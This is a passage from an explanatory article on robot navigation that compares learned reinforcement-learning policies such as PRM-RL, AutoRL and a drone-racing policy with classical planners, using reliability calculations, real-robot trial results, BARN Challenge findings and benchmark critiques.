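The learned policy also handled sensor noise better than DWA. As the simulated lidar error grew towards 0.9 metres, DWA's success rate fell to about 1%, while PRM-RL's fell by only 28%. DWA calculates its clearance directly from the readings, whereas the policy had trained on noisy ones. This is a real advantage of training, but the researchers say their robots typically show smaller errors. An engineer using DWA with a sensor that bad would probably filter the readings first.

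Both methods succeeded less often when the researchers added simulated pedestrians. With 40 pedestrians, PRM-RL still succeeded 53.1% of the time, a higher rate than DWA achieved in empty buildings.

### From one edge to a whole trip

Even if the policy completes all 20 test drives on an edge, it may fail on the next one. If every level of reliability was equally likely beforehand, the expected reliability after $s$ successes in $n$ attempts is

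$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

For 20 successes in 20 attempts, this gives 21/22, or 95.5%. Routes in Faust and colleagues' three buildings had 10.25 waypoints on average, so the estimated chance of completing a whole trip is

$$\left(\frac{21}{22}\right)^{10.25}\approx 0.62.$$

If an edge succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its estimated success rate is 86.4%, and the estimate for a trip falls to 22%. *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* uses this calculation to explain why the stricter threshold is better.

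The simulated trips went much better than these estimates, succeeding 91.7% of the time with the strict threshold and 86.5% with the looser one. For a trip of 10.25 edges to succeed 91.7% of the time, each edge has to succeed about 99.2% of the time. Twenty test drives can't establish that, because an edge with a true reliability of 95% has a 36% chance of passing all 20.

In Faust and colleagues' first version, by contrast, only 38% to 56% of trips succeeded, although the predicted rate was 91% to 95%, calculated by multiplying the observed success rates of the edges. They attribute some of the failures to the robot's momentum when its goal switched to the next waypoint. Tests of single edges would tend to miss this effect, so they can overestimate a route's success rate even if every edge is reliable by itself.

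Small risks also add up over longer routes. In the four-building complex, PRM-RL succeeded on 82.3% of trips with the usual distance limit but only 57.3% of 1,000 trips when routes could be up to 1,000 metres long. If each edge succeeds 98.6% of the time, as the looser threshold's 86.5% implies, a 40-edge route would succeed 57% of the time. Accumulated risk could therefore explain the drop without any new kind of failure.

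The paper gives a similar argument for testing whole drives instead of trusting the policy's view of its surroundings. Suppose a robot keeps a distance $d$ from the wall, and random errors with standard deviation σ push it sideways at each step. Its chance of getting through a corridor of length $L$ in steps of length $\ell$ is

$$P=\left(1-\frac{n}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\right)^{L/\ell},$$

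where $n$ is the number of nearby walls and erfc, the complementary error function, gives the probability of a large random error. With $d$ = 0.3 metres and σ = 0.1 metres, the risk from one wall is only 0.135% per step. Over 20 metres in steps of 0.2 metres, however, the robot gets through 87% of the time beside one wall and 76% of the time between two. A policy that judges safety by its current clearance would consider both corridors equally safe, but test drives reveal the difference.

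### PRM-RL on real robots

The team drove robots over 5.8 km at three sites, using maps the robots had made with SLAM. An emergency stop for a near-collision counted as a failure. The failure counts in the table are calculated from the published success rates.

| Site | Runs | Distance | Success | Failures | Longest successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office floor, 50 × 68 m | 27 | 831 m | 85.2% | 4 | 83 m |
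| Large office, 203 × 135 m, sparse roadmap | 8 | 487 m | 37.5% | 5 | 97 m |
| Large office, dense roadmap | 13 | 2,542 m | 84.6% | 2 | 221 m |
| Mock living room, 22 × 33 m, sparse roadmap | 64 | about 1.9 km for both roadmaps | 85.9% | 9 | – |
| Mock living room, dense roadmap | 64 | (included above) | 92.2% | 5 | – |

The overall success rate was 85.8%, but nearly three quarters of the runs took place in the living room, where they averaged only about 15 metres. The sites rank differently by distance travelled per failure. The living room had the highest success rate but a failure about every 140 metres, while the large office with the dense roadmap had one about every 1.3 km. The office figure is based on only two failures, so it could easily have been half or twice as large.

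Across all runs, the robots failed about once every 230 metres. A decade earlier, the PR2 with its classical planner had driven 42 km around an office and needed help only with its charger. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the PR2 could give up on a goal and drive to another, while a near-collision ended a Google robot's run. The PR2's team had also tuned its planner for that office's doors. Still, the PRM-RL trials are no evidence that a learned policy was more dependable than a well-tuned classical system, and the robot runs didn't include DWA.

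Success rates on the robots differed from those in simulation by 7.4% on average. At one site, curtains behind a glass wall threw off the robot's position estimate by half a metre. It drove dangerously close to the wall for long distances, even though it had a separate safety layer. No change to the reward would have corrected this, because the policy receives its position relative to the goal from the localisation software.

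### AutoRL on the Fetch robot

Chiang and colleagues also tested their policies on a wheeled robot called Fetch, without an automatic route planner. For path following, the robot completed an 80.6-metre route, marked out by hand, three times without a collision. Its paths were close to the simulated ones but included more turning, which the researchers attribute to the delay between sensing and acting. Three runs are too few to show how reliable the policy is.

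In another test, the point-to-point policy drove through a room where a person was playing with a dog. When something blocked its way, the robot moved away from the goal to go around it. The policy's reward penalises distance from the goal at every step, so it had learned to accept a short-term loss to reach the goal.

The only failure they observed was the one described earlier, with obstacles below the lidar's beam, such as human feet.

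### The BARN Challenge

In a competition, each team has an interest in tuning its own system, which can avoid one problem with the DWA comparisons. The BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) Challenge began in 2022 at ICRA, a major robotics conference. Teams first compete in simulation, and the best then run their systems on a real robot in three obstacle courses that the organisers build at the conference. The obstacles don't move, but the gaps are very tight. The 2023 finals used a Clearpath Jackal, and the teams whose systems drove it from start to goal fastest without hitting anything won.

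The rules score the true objective directly, so neither a learned policy's training reward nor the elegance of a classical planner's formula affects the result. They measure very little else, so a robot that passes every obstacle with a centimetre to spare beats one that leaves more room but takes a second longer.

| Year | Location | Teams in simulation | Teams invited to the finals |
|---|---|---|---|
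| 2022 | Philadelphia | about 5 | about 3 |
| 2023 | London | 10 | 6 |
| 2024 | Yokohama | – | 4 |

After the first competition, Xiao, Xu and colleagues concluded in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) that navigating such spaces was far from solved, even though it looks simple to experienced roboticists. The 2023 report on the second competition, published under the same title, says that teams still needed significant fine-tuning on site and that many struggled with dense clutter and higher speeds. The 2024 report on the third, also under that title, repeats that the earlier results had shown the problem to be far from solved.

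All the finalists had done well in simulation, but their systems needed fine-tuning for the real courses, so their places in the finals depended partly on how quickly they could adapt them. An engineer can change a classical planner's settings in minutes, whereas changing a learned policy usually means retraining it, unless the team adjusts something around the policy, such as a speed limit.

### The strongest case for learning from reward

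The best evidence that specifying behaviour by reward can beat classical methods comes from drone racing. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, trained a policy to fly a small drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. They compared it with two methods from optimal control, which uses a mathematical model of the drone to calculate the best commands:

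- Trajectory tracking spends hours computing the fastest possible flight in advance, including where the drone should be at each moment. A controller then tries to keep the drone on that schedule.
- Contouring control follows a path without a fixed schedule. It balances progress along the path against distance from it.

The learned policy has no planned path. At each step, its reward is

$$r_k=\lVert g_k-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g_k-p_k\rVert-0.01\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert,$$

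where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ the drone's position and $\omega_k$ its rate of rotation. It also receives +10 for finishing and −10 for a collision.

Unlike AutoRL's path-following reward, this progress reward doesn't encourage hovering. Both distances in a step are measured to the same gate, so there is no penalty for passing a gate and no reward for hovering in front of it.

Song and colleagues tested all three methods from 50 starting positions in simulation, first with the simple drone model used to design or train them and then with a more realistic one. They then tested the methods on a real drone. Each cell gives the average lap time and the success rate.

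| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

With the simple model, the learned policy was the slowest but the most reliable. Its advantage grew as the drone behaved less like the model.

Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the reason. In the first, they trained a policy on the same objective as the trajectory-tracking controller, to stay close to the planned flight. The policy followed the plan less accurately than the controller, and both did badly with the realistic model, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser.

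In the second, they used the same learning algorithm to train one policy to stay close to the plan and another to make progress through the gates. Both policies flew well with the simple model, but only the one rewarded for progress got through all the gates with the realistic model. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning performed better because it "optimizes a better objective".

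The explanation is convincing for trajectory tracking. If the real drone falls behind schedule, the planned position keeps advancing, and the controller can cut a corner into a gate while trying to catch up. A policy rewarded for progress has no schedule to follow, and its critic gives low values to positions near the edge of a gate.

Song and colleagues didn't test classical optimal control with the progress objective because, they say, it can't optimise that objective. The experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the method. The advantage comes from combining an objective closer to the task with an algorithm that can optimise it.

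The progress reward is a substitute that designers chose for the true objective, lap time. It works well, but without discounting, a slow lap earns almost the same total progress reward as a fast one. The incentive to drive fast comes from the discount factor and any time limit on training.

The policy also had an advantage in the main comparison because it had trained with random variations in thrust and drag, although the second experiment shows that the progress objective helped without them. The classical methods did much better on a real drone once their engineers made them more cautious. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with reduced thrust had completed every flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, and contouring control had reached 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. A racing team would choose the learned policy, which took 5.35 seconds, but an operator more concerned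 about damaging drones might prefer the slower trajectory tracking.

With a more powerful drone, the learned approach completed all 15 laps and reached 108 km/h. Three professional pilots, including a former world champion, practised on the track for a week, but a policy trained for ten minutes in simulation set faster lap times. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the policy had less delay than the pilots and almost perfect knowledge of its position from a motion-capture system. It flew closer to the gates than they did, partly because its position data was so accurate.

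Racing is also easier to specify with a reward than most tasks, because lap time and crashes cover nearly everything a racing team cares about. For an office robot, a simple progress reward leaves out much more, including startled people, blocked doorways and scraped walls.

### Adding reinforcement learning to a pretrained model

The trials described above used lidar or motion capture. He et al. tested a camera-only model that they had pretrained on recordings of robot navigation. They ran it on a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot in 25 real-world scenarios, with five attempts at each.

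| Model | Success, wheeled | Collisions per run, wheeled | Success, four-legged | Collisions per run, four-legged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 25% | 0.76 | 26% | 0.75 |
| CityWalker | 28% | 0.78 | 31% | 0.79 |
| Their model, recordings only | 32% | 0.78 | 34% | 0.91 |
| Their model with reinforcement learning | 51% | 0.60 | 55% | 0.62 |

NoMaD and CityWalker are earlier models that learned from recordings. Reinforcement learning in simulation raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on both robots, which is too much to explain by chance if each model made all 125 attempts. In simulation, increasing the number of recorded training samples from 250,000 to 750,000 added only 2 points.

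The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on which parts of the model it trained. On simulated obstacle courses, the model trained only on recordings succeeded 42% of the time. Using reinforcement learning to change its existing decision layers lowered this to 39%, while training an added module and freezing the rest raised it to 57%. Training from scratch with PPO gave the 2% mentioned earlier. The reward could therefore improve a policy that already had basic driving skills, but it couldn't replace the recordings.

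Their simulated benchmark counts a run as successful if the robot gets within 1 metre of the goal with fewer than three collisions, so a successful run can include two collisions. Among simulated pedestrians, their model had the highest success rate, 74%, but averaged 1.5 collisions per run. A rival model, MBRA, succeeded 71% of the time and averaged 1.01 collisions. The benchmark's main measure therefore ranks their model slightly higher, even though it collided about 50% more often.

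He and colleagues' model had a success rate of 51%, compared with PRM-RL's 85.8% on robots, but the tasks differed. PRM-RL had a lidar, a map and tested routes, while He and colleagues' model had to estimate distances from images in unfamiliar places. They attribute the remaining collisions to its lack of 3D perception and suggest adding depth estimates. Better sensing would probably help more here than another change to the reward.

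### Why the trials disagree

Song and colleagues argue that dividing a task into planning and control makes a robot less robust. In PRM-RL, the same division raised the success rate from 8.5% to 91.7%. Differences between the tasks explain most of this conflict. A racing drone is always given its next gate, so it has no route to find. A robot crossing a building may have to drive away from its goal for 50 metres, and its lidar readings don't show this.

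The plans also differ. The racing controller had to match a planned position at every moment, and the plan was based on a model that turned out to be wrong. PRM-RL's planner supplies a series of points with no schedule, and it uses only drives that the policy has already made in simulation. A plan seems to do less harm when it lets the policy decide how to reach the next point and when the simulated drives reflect what the robot can do.

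Results also differ on whether learned policies beat classical planners, probably mainly because of how the planners were tuned. Learned policies have their largest leads in simulation, against planners that nobody reports tuning for the test. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, the best learned policies finished 8.3 points behind the navigation software that a real facility already used. Drone racing is the main exception. There, the learned policy was faster than classical controllers tuned by experts, though less reliable than the most cautious of them.
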